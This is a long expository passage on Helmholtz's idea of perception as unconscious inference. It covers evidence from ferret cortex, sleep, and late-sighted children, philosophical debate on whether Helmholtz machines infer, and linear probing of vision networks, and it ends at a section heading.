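Neurons in the visual cortex keep firing in complete darkness. On one account, each momentary pattern of firing is a sample from the brain's distribution over hidden causes. While the eyes receive an image, the patterns are samples from the posterior. Without an image, only the prior remains. If the brain's model fits the images it receives, averaging the posterior over all of them gives back the prior:

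Σ p(x) p(h|x) = p(h)

In the shaded-disc example, the prior probability of a bump lit from above is 0.45. Its posterior probability is 0.9 for the half of discs that are bright at the top and 0 for the rest, so the average posterior is also 0.45. If an experimenter showed only discs that were bright at the top, the average would be 0.9, and the average posterior distribution over all four scenes would differ from the prior by 1 bit of KL divergence. The average posterior should therefore match the prior for natural images but not for an artificial selection.

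Berkes, Orbán and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model*, tested this prediction in awake ferrets, which are useful for such work because their eyes open only about 30 days after birth. They recorded from 16 animals, about four in each age group, using a row of 16 electrodes in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. The animals sat in the dark or watched a film of natural scenes, moving gratings or random noise. An earlier summary of the project, *Evidence of statistically optimal inference and learning in the visual cortex*, describes the measurement. The researchers divided the recordings into 2-millisecond slices and noted which electrodes picked up activity in each, giving 65,536 possible patterns. They then computed the KL divergence between the distributions of patterns in the dark and during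 the film.

The divergence fell with age, and in mature animals the two distributions were very close. Activity in the dark also resembled responses to natural scenes more than responses to gratings or noise, as the theory predicts.

Okun, Yger and Harris objected in 2012 that much of the match could arise simply because cortical neurons tend to become active and quiet together. If these swings are alike in darkness and during a film, the patterns will look alike too. They built artificial data that kept each neuron's firing rate and the swings of the whole population but otherwise scrambled which neurons fired together. The divergences between the scrambled darkness and film data were nearly the same as those in the real data.

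Fiser, Lengyel and colleagues (2013) replied in *How (not) to assess the importance of correlations* that this comparison was bound to succeed, because two identical distributions will still match after both are scrambled in the same way. They instead compared the scrambled dark activity with the real film activity. The divergence between the two did not fall significantly with age, so the particular combinations of neurons that fired together did matter.

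In a reply with the same main title, Okun, Yger and Harris (2013) showed that even this doesn't demonstrate learning. They simulated a network with random connections that never changed. The divergence between its spontaneous and input-driven activity was 45 bits per second, and it rose to 74 when they scrambled the spontaneous activity. The network showed the same effect as the ferrets because the same wiring shaped its activity in both conditions. Fiser and colleagues pointed out that nobody had shown that a random network would prefer natural scenes to gratings and noise, as the ferrets' cortex did.

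Both groups agreed that a match between spontaneous and evoked activity does not by itself show that an animal has learned a model of its surroundings. Fiser and colleagues noted that their 2011 paper used words like "adapt" 13 times and never used words like "learn". Both groups also discussed new experiments in which spontaneous and evoked activity became more similar with age even in ferrets whose eyelids were sewn shut until the recording. Okun and colleagues took this as evidence that much of the change is due to maturation. Fiser and colleagues emphasised the oldest group, in which normal vision did make a difference.

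Trägenap, Whitney and colleagues (2022) followed this change more closely in *The nature-nurture transform underlying the emergence of reliable cortical representations*, imaging activity across several millimetres of ferret cortex. They recorded 11 animals at eye opening and again four to seven days later. At first, a grating evoked strong patterns that differed from one showing to the next and only loosely resembled the spontaneous ones. After a few days of vision, the patterns were reliable and their alignment with spontaneous activity had risen several-fold. In three ferrets whose eyelids were sewn shut for that week, the alignment did not increase.

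This is good evidence that visual experience drives the early convergence, but it doesn't fit the Bayesian account neatly. Trägenap and colleagues used gratings, the kind of stimulus for which the 2011 study had found a poorer match. The two studies differ so much in scale and measure that their results may not conflict. Trägenap and colleagues also explain their findings without a prior or posterior. In their model, connections within the cortex amplify certain patterns, and experience brings the signals from the eyes into line with those patterns.

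Other work also suggests that shared circuitry could explain much of the resemblance. *Self-organization of modular activity in immature cortical networks* reports that using light to stimulate immature cortex directly and uniformly evoked nearly the same set of patterns as the cortex produced spontaneously. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* adds that even a network with only upward connections would turn noise in the eye into structured activity, and that this structure would change as the network learned.

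Zebrafish show the opposite trend. In *Spontaneous and evoked activity patterns diverge over development*, Avitan, Pujic and colleagues (2021) imaged the tectum, the main visual centre of a fish's brain, in 42 larvae between 4 and 15 days old. Each larva spent 30 minutes in the dark and then saw 180 small spots about the size of its prey. The evoked patterns moved further from the spontaneous ones as the larvae aged, and the researchers concluded that spontaneous activity in this system does not develop into a Bayesian prior. This is stronger evidence against a general rule for all brains than against the cortical hypothesis, because the tectum isn't cortex and a series of spots is a poor sample of natural vision.

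Researchers still use the sampling theory. In *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability*, Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli (2025) used it to explain how pairs of neurons in the macaque primary visual cortex share variability. Even a perfect match between spontaneous and evoked activity would leave two questions open.

This test does not show whether the brain's model has the right causes. An animal that wrongly expected light from below would also pass, because its model would fit the shaded discs just as well.

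It is also unclear which learning rule produced the match. Asabuki and Clopath's *Embedding stochastic dynamics of the environment in spontaneous activity by prediction-based plasticity* (2025) used learning rules quite unlike wake-sleep to make simulated spontaneous activity reflect the statistics of past input. *Predictive learning rules generate a cortical-like replay of probabilistic sensory experiences* did the same with simulated neurons that learn to reduce the mismatch between stimulus-evoked and internally driven activity. Similar activity patterns are therefore weak evidence for any particular rule.

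### Sleep and replay

If the brain has a sleep phase like the Helmholtz machine's, activity should run from higher areas to lower ones when the brain is cut off from its senses, and the upward connections should learn from that activity.

Simulations show that dream-like phases can be useful. Nicolas Deperrois and colleagues described one in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming* (2022). Their network learns in three phases:

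1. In the waking phase, it encodes photographs, learns to reconstruct them and stores the codes in a memory that stands for the hippocampus, a brain structure important for remembering events.
2. In a phase modelled on non-REM sleep, it takes one stored code, generates an image from it, covers parts of the image and learns to recover the code.
3. In a phase modelled on REM sleep, when people have their most vivid dreams, it mixes several memories with noise and generates a new image. The upward pathway learns to tell such images from real ones, and the downward pathway learns to fool it.

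The second phase is close to the sleep phase of a Helmholtz machine, except that its fantasies start from memories instead of random draws from the prior. The third works like a generative adversarial network. When Deperrois and colleagues left out the REM phase, a simple readout was worse at using the network's codes to distinguish kinds of object. The non-REM phase mainly helped the network cope with partly hidden objects. These results show that such phases would be useful, but not that animals have them, and the modellers chose the names "REM" and "non-REM" themselves.

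The wake and sleep phases might also alternate much faster than night and day. In 2023 Tom George and colleagues modelled the hippocampus and neighbouring areas as a Helmholtz machine that switches between upward and downward phases at the pace of the theta rhythm, a brain wave of about 5 to 10 cycles per second. The network learned to predict its sensory input and to keep track of its position from its movements.

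Recordings from animals provide more limited evidence. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton found that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again in the sleep that followed. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted sharp-wave ripples, the brief bursts during which much of this replay occurs, while rats rested after training. These rats learned a maze more slowly than controls that received the same electrical pulses outside the ripples. Replay therefore seems to matter for memory, but it repeats past experience, whereas the machine's fantasies are new examples drawn from its model.

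Waking animals also show something like alternating phases. *Sensory Encoding Alternates With Hippocampal Ripples across Cycles of Forebrain Spiking Cascades* draws on recordings of about 22,000 neurons in 32 mice, many made while the mice looked at pictures. Periods when the brain encoded the pictures well alternated with periods of frequent hippocampal ripples.

Avi Karni and colleagues found in 1994 that volunteers who practised spotting a patch of differently tilted lines improved overnight, unless the experimenters kept interrupting their REM sleep. Interrupting deep non-REM sleep did not prevent the improvement. The experiment ties REM sleep to a visual skill, but it doesn't show what the sleeping brain was learning from. None of these studies tracked the strengths of upward and downward connections separately, which would be the direct test of wake-sleep.

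### Raised in a controlled world

In the 1950s Eckhard Hess studied the pecking of newly hatched chicks, which Helmholtz had struggled to explain. He fitted them with prism goggles that shifted their view about 7 degrees to one side, and their pecks missed by that amount. Over the next few days the pecks landed closer together, as they did in normal chicks, but stayed off target. Helmholtz's human subjects adapted to prisms within minutes, so the chicks' improvement looks like maturation rather than learning.

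In a study published in 1970, Wayne Hershberger tested the assumption that light comes from above. He raised chicks in cages lit from below and then had them judge photographs of bumps and dents. The chicks still responded as though the light came from above, so this prior seems to be inborn, at least in chickens. That doesn't settle the question for people, because Adams and colleagues found that the human assumption about light shifts with practice.

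Chicks learn to recognise objects from what they see. In 2013 Justin Wood reported raising chicks for their first two weeks with a single object on a screen, visible only from a narrow range of angles. They could later recognise it from new angles. Justin and Samantha Wood (2018) then showed that this depends on smooth motion. Chicks that saw an object's views in scrambled order did much worse at recognising it from new angles. The chicks were given no labels, so the experiments are good evidence that an animal can learn to recognise objects without them. They also suggest that the order of the images matters, and the 1995 machines had no information about order.

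Mammals also need experience for some visual abilities but not for others. According to *The development of direction selectivity in ferret visual cortex* (2006), neurons that prefer edges of one orientation are already present when a ferret's eyes open. Neurons that prefer one direction of movement appear several days later, and only if the animal can see. The timing of visual experience matters too. When Griswold and Van Hooser opened ferrets' eyes early, many neurons developed abnormal responses to flicker speed, and spontaneous activity was much higher than normal (*Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, 2025).

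Before an animal's eyes open, its brain may train on internally generated data. *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex* describes how waves of spontaneous activity in the retinas of newborn rats set off bursts in the visual cortex. Albert, Schnabel and Field (2008), in *Innate Visual Learning through Spontaneous Activity Patterns*, proposed that the visual system learns from such patterns in the same way as it later learns from images. Their simulations used simplified patterns of this kind to start building an efficient code for natural scenes. As in the sleep phase, the training data come from inside, but the generator would have evolved rather than been learned from the world. The proposal also blurs the line between Hering's inborn abilities and Helmholtz's learned ones, since the animal would learn from patterns produced by an inherited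 mechanism.

### People who gained sight late

Some children born with cataracts have surgery only years later, which lets researchers test vision without earlier practice. Richard Held and colleagues (2011) tested five such patients in India, aged 8 to 17. Soon after surgery, the patients could match one seen shape to another 92% of the time. They could pick out by eye a shape they had just felt only 58% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they improved quickly with practice. Helmholtz was therefore right that people have to learn how sight and touch correspond, although the patients could tell shapes apart by eye sooner than the older cases he cited would suggest.

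Tapan Gandhi and colleagues (2015) showed nine newly sighted children two illusions in which lines of equal length look unequal. Many psychologists had attributed these illusions to years of experience with perspective, such as seeing roads appear to narrow with distance. The children saw both illusions straight after surgery, so such experience can't fully explain them.

Shading gave the opposite result. Ayelet McKyton and colleagues (2015) tested children in Ethiopia who had cataract surgery years after birth. The children soon learned to find the odd item in a display by its colour, size or outline. Most could not find it when it differed only in shading, such as a dent among bumps, and they had improved little a year later.

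Years without clear vision may damage the brain's ability to use shading even if that ability was inborn, so this finding does not establish that people learn to see shape from shading. The studies also have few participants, and cataracts let some blurred light through, so the children had some visual experience. The studies are better evidence of which abilities survive long deprivation than of where those abilities came from.

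### The hollow face

From a few steps away, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face that bulges outwards, even to people who know it is hollow and have just touched it. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who revived Helmholtz's theory in the twentieth century, took this as evidence that knowledge about faces can override the signals from the eyes.

Harold Hill and Alan Johnston (2007) found that knowledge about faces only partly explains the hollow-face illusion. The illusion was stronger for upright masks with natural colouring and familiar shading, which suggests that experience with faces contributes. They traced the illusion itself to a general preference for seeing ambiguous images as convex, which also affects judgements of shaded discs.

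The illusion also doesn't affect every action. Grzegorz Króliczak and colleagues (2006) asked people to flick small targets off a hollow face. Although they saw the face as bulging towards them, their fingers went to where the targets really were. The brain therefore has more than one estimate of the same surface, and the one people see is not always the most accurate.

The hollow-mask illusion persists even when viewers know the mask is hollow, which fits Helmholtz's claim that knowledge does not correct perception. It also fits a Helmholtz machine, because knowing that the mask is hollow would not change any recognition weights. But any bottom-up network with fixed weights would behave the same way, whether it had learned with labels, without them or not at all.

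## Is the machine's recognition an inference in Helmholtz's sense?

A network with fixed weights would make the same mistake as people do about the hollow mask, so behaviour alone cannot show that either of them infers anything. Philosophers have therefore asked what has to happen between the image and the answer. According to Hatfield, anyone who claims that perception is literally inference must describe the premises, explain how the perceiver comes to hold them, describe the step to the conclusion and the conclusion itself, and explain how reaching it amounts to seeing something.

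### Five demands and a shifter image

The shifter problem, which one of the 1995 machines learned to solve, is a good test case because the right answer is clear. If a row of eight positions has dots at 3 and 5, and the copy below it has dots at 4 and 6, the copy has shifted one place to the right.

In Helmholtz's terms, the minor premise is the pattern of pixels. The major premise is the perceiver's general knowledge that in such images the copy always moves one place, left as often as right. A person could write this down as a sentence, but in the machine it exists only as two sets of weights. The generative weights lead from a direction to likely dots, and the recognition weights lead from dots to a likely direction.

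The machine acquired these premises through wake-sleep learning, but not entirely from experience. *Lecture 11* (2025), a set of notes on the psychologist Michael Turvey's lectures on perception, repeats his complaint that Helmholtz's theory needs "loans of intelligence", assumptions that the perceiver did not get from experience. Helmholtz acknowledged one such assumption, the law of causality. The machine also depends on things it did not learn, including its layers, its learning rule and the experimenters' decision to show it only shifted dots.

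The machine reaches its conclusion by arithmetic. For example, a hidden unit could have hand-set weights of 4 from position 3 in the original and 4 from position 4 in the copy, with a bias of −6. If both dots are present, the total input is 2 and the unit's value is 0.88. With one dot the value is 0.12, and with none it is 0.002. The unit therefore detects a dot that has moved right from position 3.

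With a similar unit for every position and both directions, two units for rightward moves reach 0.88 in the example. One unit for leftward moves also reaches 0.88, because the copy has a dot just to the left of the original's dot at 5. A top unit that adds up each side gets about 1.8 for right and 1.1 for left, so it outputs "right". A careful person would be certain, because a move to the left would have put a dot at position 2, where the copy has none. The units only count pairs, so the output is correct but less certain than the evidence allows.

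The conclusion is the state of the top unit, or of two top units in the network that Dayan, Hinton and colleagues trained. So four of Hatfield's demands have an answer in the machine. The fifth does not, because nothing in the machine explains why the dots would look shifted to anyone.

### Machinery, content and how things look

Hatfield also described three problems for inferential theories. One is identifying the mechanism that does the inferring. Alhazen, Descartes and Helmholtz all thought that perception uses the same mechanism as ordinary thought. The psychologist Irvin Rock and the philosopher Jerry Fodor later argued that perception has its own mechanism, partly because illusions persist even when people know they are illusions. The mechanism is easy to identify in a Helmholtz machine, since anyone can inspect every step. But the machine does no ordinary thinking, so its perception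 can't share a mechanism with thought.

Another problem is whether the visual system could understand the premises of an inference. Hatfield's example is colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour in different lights. Some researchers describe this as estimating the surface's reflectance function, the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. People developed that concept only after Newton, but our ancestors had three-colour vision hundreds of thousands of years earlier. It is hard to believe their visual systems reasoned with the concept.

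A network avoids this problem because its units respond to patterns without describing them in concepts. For Hatfield, though, this means the process no longer counts as inference. A computer keyboard follows a rule when it produces a different symbol with the shift key held down, but it doesn't infer anything.

The remaining problem is how a conclusion could produce an experience. Helmholtz thought that the conclusions of perception are themselves images, built from sensations and memories of sensations. Rock and Fodor put the reasoning into an inner language, so they have to explain how a sentence in that language becomes the experience of seeing a room. The machine could turn its conclusion back into pixels by running its generative weights, but it doesn't do this when it recognises an image, and the pixels would not be an experience either. This counts little against the machine in particular,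 since Hatfield thought that nobody had solved the problem, whether or not they believed in perceptual inference.

By Hatfield's standard, then, the machine probably doesn't infer. It is less clear whether Helmholtz's perceivers do. As Hatfield reads him, their major premises are associations, which operate without any understanding of what they mean. Hatfield also compares some neural networks to Helmholtz's theory with the felt qualities of sensation removed. So the machine can do what Helmholtz described without inferring in Hatfield's sense.

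### Inference as growing coherence

Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, argues that machines in Helmholtz's tradition literally infer. The paper defends a less demanding idea of inference that comes from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. Suppose someone believes P and that P implies Q, then finds that Q is false. These beliefs can't all be true, but logic doesn't determine which one to give up. Harman thought that people deal with such cases by revising their whole view at once, looking for the most coherent explanation of everything they know while changing as little as they can.

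Inference in this sense doesn't require sentences, consciousness or rules of logic. Kiefer's best example is an early Boltzmann machine that Hinton and Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit stands for a hypothesis, which counts as true when the unit is on. Connections link hypotheses that support or exclude each other, and the network's energy measures how badly the current hypotheses fit the evidence and one another. When an image arrives, the units keep updating one another until the energy settles at a low level, which means the network has moved to a more coherent set of hypotheses. The rule for switching a unit on has the same form as Bayes' rule.

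Free energy combines both of Harman's principles, because it penalises moving away from the prior and leaving the image unexplained. In the three-unit machine, raising the probability of the hidden cause from 0.5 to 0.88 lowers the free energy, because it reduces the penalty for unexplained pixels by more than it increases the penalty for moving away from the prior.

However, the timing of this fall is awkward for Kiefer. The 1983 network lowers its energy while it processes an image. A Helmholtz machine lowers its free energy over thousands of training steps, and once trained it produces 0.88 immediately. Kiefer concedes that the Helmholtz machine "arguably does not implement" inference in Harman's sense, because its prior expectations have no active role during recognition. Training still makes its answers more coherent. Kiefer also allows that simple feedforward systems, in which signals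 travel only upwards, may not represent anything and so may not infer.

A change of view also requires an earlier view, but the recogniser computes its answer from the pixels alone and overwrites whatever its units held before. Kiefer's argument works for the 1983 network but is much weaker for the Helmholtz machine.

### Tuned to its surroundings

*Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* (Orlandi, 2015) argues that Bayesian models of perception describe a system that has adapted to its environment and needs no represented premises. The idea goes back to the psychologist James Gibson, who thought that the light reaching the eye is rich enough to guide perception without inference.

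Bayesian accounts of the shaded disc begin with two hypotheses, a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below. Orlandi objects that an ambiguous image fits endlessly many scenes, and a general assumption that light comes from overhead cannot narrow these to two. Orlandi thinks the image itself must narrow them, because in our world such patterns usually come from bumps or dents. If the image can narrow endless possibilities to two, it can also select one of the two.

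Orlandi gives several reasons to think that a prior is a bias, a built-in or acquired lean towards certain answers. Priors don't seem to be maps, pictures or sentences. They work only within perception, and illusions show that contrary evidence doesn't shift them. Scientists have also built successful Bayesian models of cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits, and few people would say that those cells reason.

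This describes recognition weights well. They make some answers more likely than others, and nothing reads them or uses them for another purpose. Orlandi makes the same point about neural networks in general, which can learn to detect faces by adjusting their connections until their errors are small.

The shaded disc is a problem for Orlandi too, because a system could not become tuned to overhead light from the images alone. The information has to come from something else, such as touch or natural selection, and Orlandi does allow for tuning over evolutionary time. The objection therefore applies to any learner that has only images, whether it infers or adapts.

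Orlandi's test for representation gives a mixed result for the machine. On this test, a representation can stand in for what is absent, as a map does, while a state that only tracks what is present is a detector. When the machine recognises an image, its hidden units respond only to the image present. In the sleep phase, the same units take on states with no image present and produce one. Kiefer similarly defends Helmholtzian models in general, arguing that the model as a whole can work like a map even if no single unit does, and that it can model absent things in dreams and mental imagery. For the Helmholtz machine, this defence depends entirely on the generative weights.

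A review of Orlandi's *The Innocent Eye* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews welcomes the book's attention to the environment but does not find its view a compelling alternative to the theory that the visual system constructs what we see.

### Does an inference need someone to make it?

Some philosophers think that inference is something a person does. Paul Boghossian requires that thinkers take their premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason. John Broome requires less, but the conclusion must still seem right to the thinker. A Helmholtz machine does not obviously meet either condition.

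Kiefer replies that people often draw conclusions without deliberating, including ones they would rather not draw. Someone can also give up on a problem, take a nap and wake up with the solution, and the natural explanation is that they reasoned in their sleep. A conclusion may not have to seem right to the reasoner either, since animals can probably reason without checking their own reasoning. Kiefer suggests that "taking" premises to support a conclusion may just be a reliable disposition to draw it from them, provided that doing so tends to lead from truths to truths. The trained machine has such a disposition whenever its generative model is roughly correct.

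A related objection is that a part of a person, such as the visual system, cannot infer. Kirk Ludwig and Wade Munroe defend this position in a chapter discussed in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Inference and Consciousness*. Hatfield saw no reason to rule such inferences out in advance. We may need to reserve words like "belief" for whole people in law and morality, but not in psychology. The objection also doesn't apply well to the machine, because the machine is not part of a larger thinker who could do the inferring instead.

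Colombo and Laukaityte (2025), in *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems*, want a definition of inference that matches how scientists use the word. They count a transition between representations as an inference if it can be judged more or less rational, given the information that matters to the organism. This doesn't require consciousness or language. In a blog post about the chapter, they place transitions on a continuum from mere causation to conscious, verbal reasoning, and they count speed, economy and usefulness as part of what makes an inference rational. The Helmholtz machine is fast and economical, but nothing is useful to it because it has no needs or goals. It would therefore sit closer to the causal end than an animal with the same recognition network.

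Paul Bello objected in a comment on the post that deliberate reasoning is generally more flexible than anything the visual system does, so a sharp boundary between the two may still be necessary. Helmholtz would have favored a continuum. He said that calling perceptions unconscious conclusions meant "making a distinction of some sort" between them and conscious ones, but he considered the difference superficial.

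### One pass through the network

The hardest objection to calling the machine's recognition an inference comes from its inventors. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues wrote that the generative model is "superfluous" during recognition. After training, an engineer could delete every generative weight, and the remaining function from pixels to probabilities would recognise images exactly as before.

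One way to defend the machine is to say that training has compiled its inferences into habit. Descartes similarly thought that children judge where things are, and that repetition turns these judgements into habits that adults no longer notice. Adults see a straight stick in water as bent because of such a habit, even when they know it is straight. George Berkeley thought instead that people learn to see distance by associating sensations that occur together, such as a feeling in the eye muscles and the length of a reach. He did not consider a blind connection of this kind an inference.

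The machine does not fit Descartes's account, because it never goes through a stage of working out its answers slowly. Its recognition weights learn from fantasies paired with their causes, and so from what has occurred together, as in Helmholtz's account of major premises. Unlike Berkeley, Helmholtz called the result an inference. The machine partly supports this view, because its associations come from a model of how images arise and, if the recogniser is flexible enough, end up agreeing with Bayes' rule.

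The opposing view is that no inference takes place. Suppose an engineer copies the recognition weights into a new network that never had a generative half. The two networks compute the same answers by the same steps. If the trained machine infers, then either the copy does too or whether a process is an inference depends on its history.

If the prior changed, the two networks would no longer match. In the three-unit machine, the recognition bias is −2, the sum of the log prior odds, which are 0, and −1 for each of the two pixels. This one number combines the prior with what the machine has learned about pixels. If the hidden cause became present nine times in ten instead of half the time, the log prior odds would rise to 2.2 and the correct bias would be 0.2.

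| Image | Old recogniser's probability that the cause is present | Correct probability under the new prior |
|---|---|---|
| both pixels on | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| one pixel on | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| both pixels off | 0.12 | 0.55 |

A reasoner that kept the prior separate would need to change only one number to update it. Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian, whom Orlandi quotes, define a Bayesian observer as one with access to "separate representations of gain, likelihood, and prior", a definition that a trained recogniser doesn't meet.

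If the engineer changes the complete machine's generative bias, the machine can still recover without new images. A few hundred fantasies during sleep, at a learning rate of 0.1, would take the recogniser most of the way to the correct answers. The copy, by contrast, would need new training examples from outside. So if compiled inference is the right description, it applies to the whole machine, including its sleep, rather than to a single pass through the recognition weights.

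The machine adapts much more slowly if it has to learn the change itself. The generative bias learns from the recogniser's outputs, and the old recogniser would give the cause an average probability of only 0.64 on the new images. The first wake phase would therefore set the prior near 0.64, and the machine would need many more rounds to reach 0.9.

Kiefer would probably reject this test for inference. People often ignore base rates, the background frequencies of events, and Kiefer regards this as correct Bayesian reasoning from a wrong base rate. The old recogniser makes the same kind of mistake, so on this account its slow updating shows that it has an outdated premise, not that it lacks one.

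People show some signs of holding the prior separately. Adams and colleagues found that a shift in the light-from-above assumption carried over to a new task, which would not be expected if each task had its own compiled habit. But an early stage of vision shared by both tasks could produce the same result. Behaviour that looks Bayesian is weaker evidence. *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference* (2025) describes a trained model that reproduces several human biases, such as a pull towards the average of what it has seen, although nobody wrote a prior or likelihood into it. This shows that a system can learn its premises, but not whether it holds them separately.

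Other models use the prior during recognition. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Olshausen, 2026) describes a model of the primary visual cortex whose prior is a matrix of interactions between pairs of hidden causes. The causes influence one another repeatedly while the network processes an image, which lets it restore long contours in extremely unclear pictures. A researcher can examine the matrix and trace how it shapes the answer. If the cortex works like this, Kiefer's argument applies better to brains than to the Helmholtz machine. The argument would also apply better to Dayan and Hinton's hybrid, which refines the recogniser's first guess by sampling.

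### Helmholtz's six claims

The machine can now be compared with the six claims drawn from Helmholtz's own writings.

| Helmholtz's claim | What the machine does | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Inference from effect to cause | Goes from pixels to hidden causes, which may not be the real ones | mostly |
| Premises learned from experience | Learns its weights from images, within a design that people chose | mostly |
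| Same kind of process as ordinary induction | Extends past regularities to new images without words, but has no conscious reasoning to compare | partly |
| Testing by action | Cannot move, or choose what it sees | no |
| Signs and not copies | Has hidden states that need not resemble their causes, though chance can vary them for the same image | mostly |
| Unconscious and resistant to knowledge | Ignores everything except the image, as any fixed network would | yes, but easily |

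The missing claim matters more than its single row suggests, because Helmholtz thought perceivers learned what their sensations mean by acting. The machine has a partial substitute, since the wake phase tests its generative model against real images, but it does not choose those images.

The shifter problem shows what the machine loses by being unable to move its input. Suppose it could slide the copy one place to the left. The two rows would then line up exactly if the copy had moved right, and would be two places apart if the copy had moved left. In the earlier example, one such movement would remove the confusion that the accidental leftward pair caused.

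Movement would also give the machine's answer a meaning it lacks. The bar experiments showed that the machine has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so "right" is only the experimenters' name for one state of its top units. If the machine could slide the copy, it might learn to associate this state with the movement that makes the rows match. This is close to Helmholtz's account of how local signs gain a spatial meaning.

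Adding action takes more than letting the machine lower its free energy by moving. Kiefer mentions active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, in which organisms act to make their sensations match their predictions. In the three-unit machine, the image with one pixel on has a surprise of 2.35 bits and the image with both on has 1.72. An agent that could switch on the second pixel would lower its surprise but learn nothing about the hidden cause. Helmholtz's child turns the toy over to find out what the other side looks like. To imitate the child, an agent has to choose movements whose results would differ if its guess were wrong, and some versions of active inference favor such movements.

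For Helmholtz, perceiving was partly something people do. Zięba (2026), in a philosophical article on unconscious perceptual judgement, likewise challenges the common assumption that perception happens to, or in, the perceiver. Some later systems come closer to this idea, including Tom George and colleagues' model of the hippocampus. V-JEPA 2.1 can guide a robot arm, but the model's encoder learned to see without using the robot's movements.

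## What a vision system's internal states can be taken to mean

The states inside a network, like Helmholtz's signs, need not resemble their causes. A hidden unit's activity is only a number, and we can't tell from the number alone what it stands for. If a unit's activity in a trained vision system rises and falls with some property of the scene, several conclusions are possible, and they need different evidence.

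### Four claims about one unit

Suppose a network has learned from many shaded discs, and one of its units comes on whenever a disc is brighter at the top than at the bottom. Since light comes from above nine times in ten, the unit is on for 90% of bumps and 10% of dents. Someone might make four claims about it, from weakest to strongest:

1. The unit's state correlates with the shape of the disc.
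2. A probe can read the shape from the unit.
3. The network uses the unit when it produces an answer about shape.
4. The network represents shape as a cause of the image.

The unit correlates with shape, and a probe that reads it will identify the right shape 90% of the time. The same would hold if an engineer had wired the unit by hand to compare two brightnesses. Whether the network uses the unit depends on the connections that lead out of it. The unit does not represent shape and light as separate causes. If a cast shadow revealed that the light came from below, a network that separated the two would change its answer from bump to dent, but this unit would stay on.

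Correlations between a vision system's internal states and properties of a scene are easy to find. Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, examined photographs with sensor-recorded depth. When two objects were at clearly different heights in the picture, the lower one was closer in 76.3% of cases. A unit that registered only height in the picture would therefore correlate with distance.

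### Reading a property with a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number h in a layer's activity by a weight w and adds up the results:

estimate = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

As with the readout on DINOv3, the network stays frozen, and only the probe's weights and the constant b learn.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and passes information between them through a series of layers. The network had learned only to name what photographs show. In pictures of rooms, a linear probe with 769 weights estimated each patch's distance with an average error of 0.875 metres. This probe did best on the eighth of 12 layers, while a probe for edges did best on the fifth. A distance probe with about 197,000 weights did slightly worse, so the distance information seems to be in a simple form.

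Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, tested networks that had learned without labels, along with video generators. Their probe was a small transformer that received a network's activity for four frames of a video. It estimated the depth of each visible point and its position in a 3D space shared by all the frames. The table shows the position and depth errors, which are on different scales. Lower is better for both.

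| Network | Training | Position error, single objects | Position error, large scenes | Depth error, single objects | Depth error, large scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | images | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.209 | 0.534 |
| V-JEPA | videos | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.214 | 0.613 |
| Wan 2.1 (14 billion weights) | videos with text | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.151 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R | 3D reconstruction | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.145 | 0.514 |

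The video generator did almost as well as Fast3R, a network trained to reconstruct 3D scenes, and beat it on the large scenes, which Fast3R had not been trained on. The reference answers came from VGGT, another reconstruction network, so the errors measure disagreement with VGGT rather than with physical measurements.

An image generator's output can also show surface shape, without a probe. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) tests image-editing models by prompting them in words to recolour a photograph according to the direction each surface faces. The best model was wrong by 17.69 degrees on average, about the same as Vision Banana, which had extra training for such tasks. A model could score poorly on this test because it has not learned the colour code, even if it represents the shape correctly.

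### What the probe can do by itself

*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a powerful enough probe can, without help from the network, recover any property that is computable from the input, so its accuracy means little without a control. A linear probe's failure is also weak evidence that the network lacks the information, because the network may hold it in another form.

One standard control, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure:

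selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If selectivity is low, the probe's success may come from its own capacity to learn patterns. Other controls change the network or the image.

| Control | What it tests | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | whether the probe can learn arbitrary answers | spatial arrangement, read from the model LLaVA-NeXT | 25.4% correct |
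| Use an untrained network | whether the design alone supplies the information | depth of patches in rooms | error of about 1.1 metres, against 0.875 after training |
| Process each frame separately | whether the probe itself connects the frames | 3D position in large scenes, DINOv2 | error of 2.814, against 1.051 for Wan 2.1 |
| Replace the photograph with a grey image | whether the reading depends on the picture | which of two objects is closer, Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.3% correct, against 82.6% |

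The shuffled-label result comes from *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), and the others from Sanghavi, Huang and colleagues, and Zou and Marttinen. The untrained network does surprisingly well. Sanghavi's explanation is that even random weights pass on where each patch is, and in pictures of rooms the bottom of the image is usually closer. Most of the probe's accuracy on depth therefore doesn't depend on training the network, and only the difference of about 0.2 metres between the trained and untrained networks is evidence of learning.

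### Changing a state

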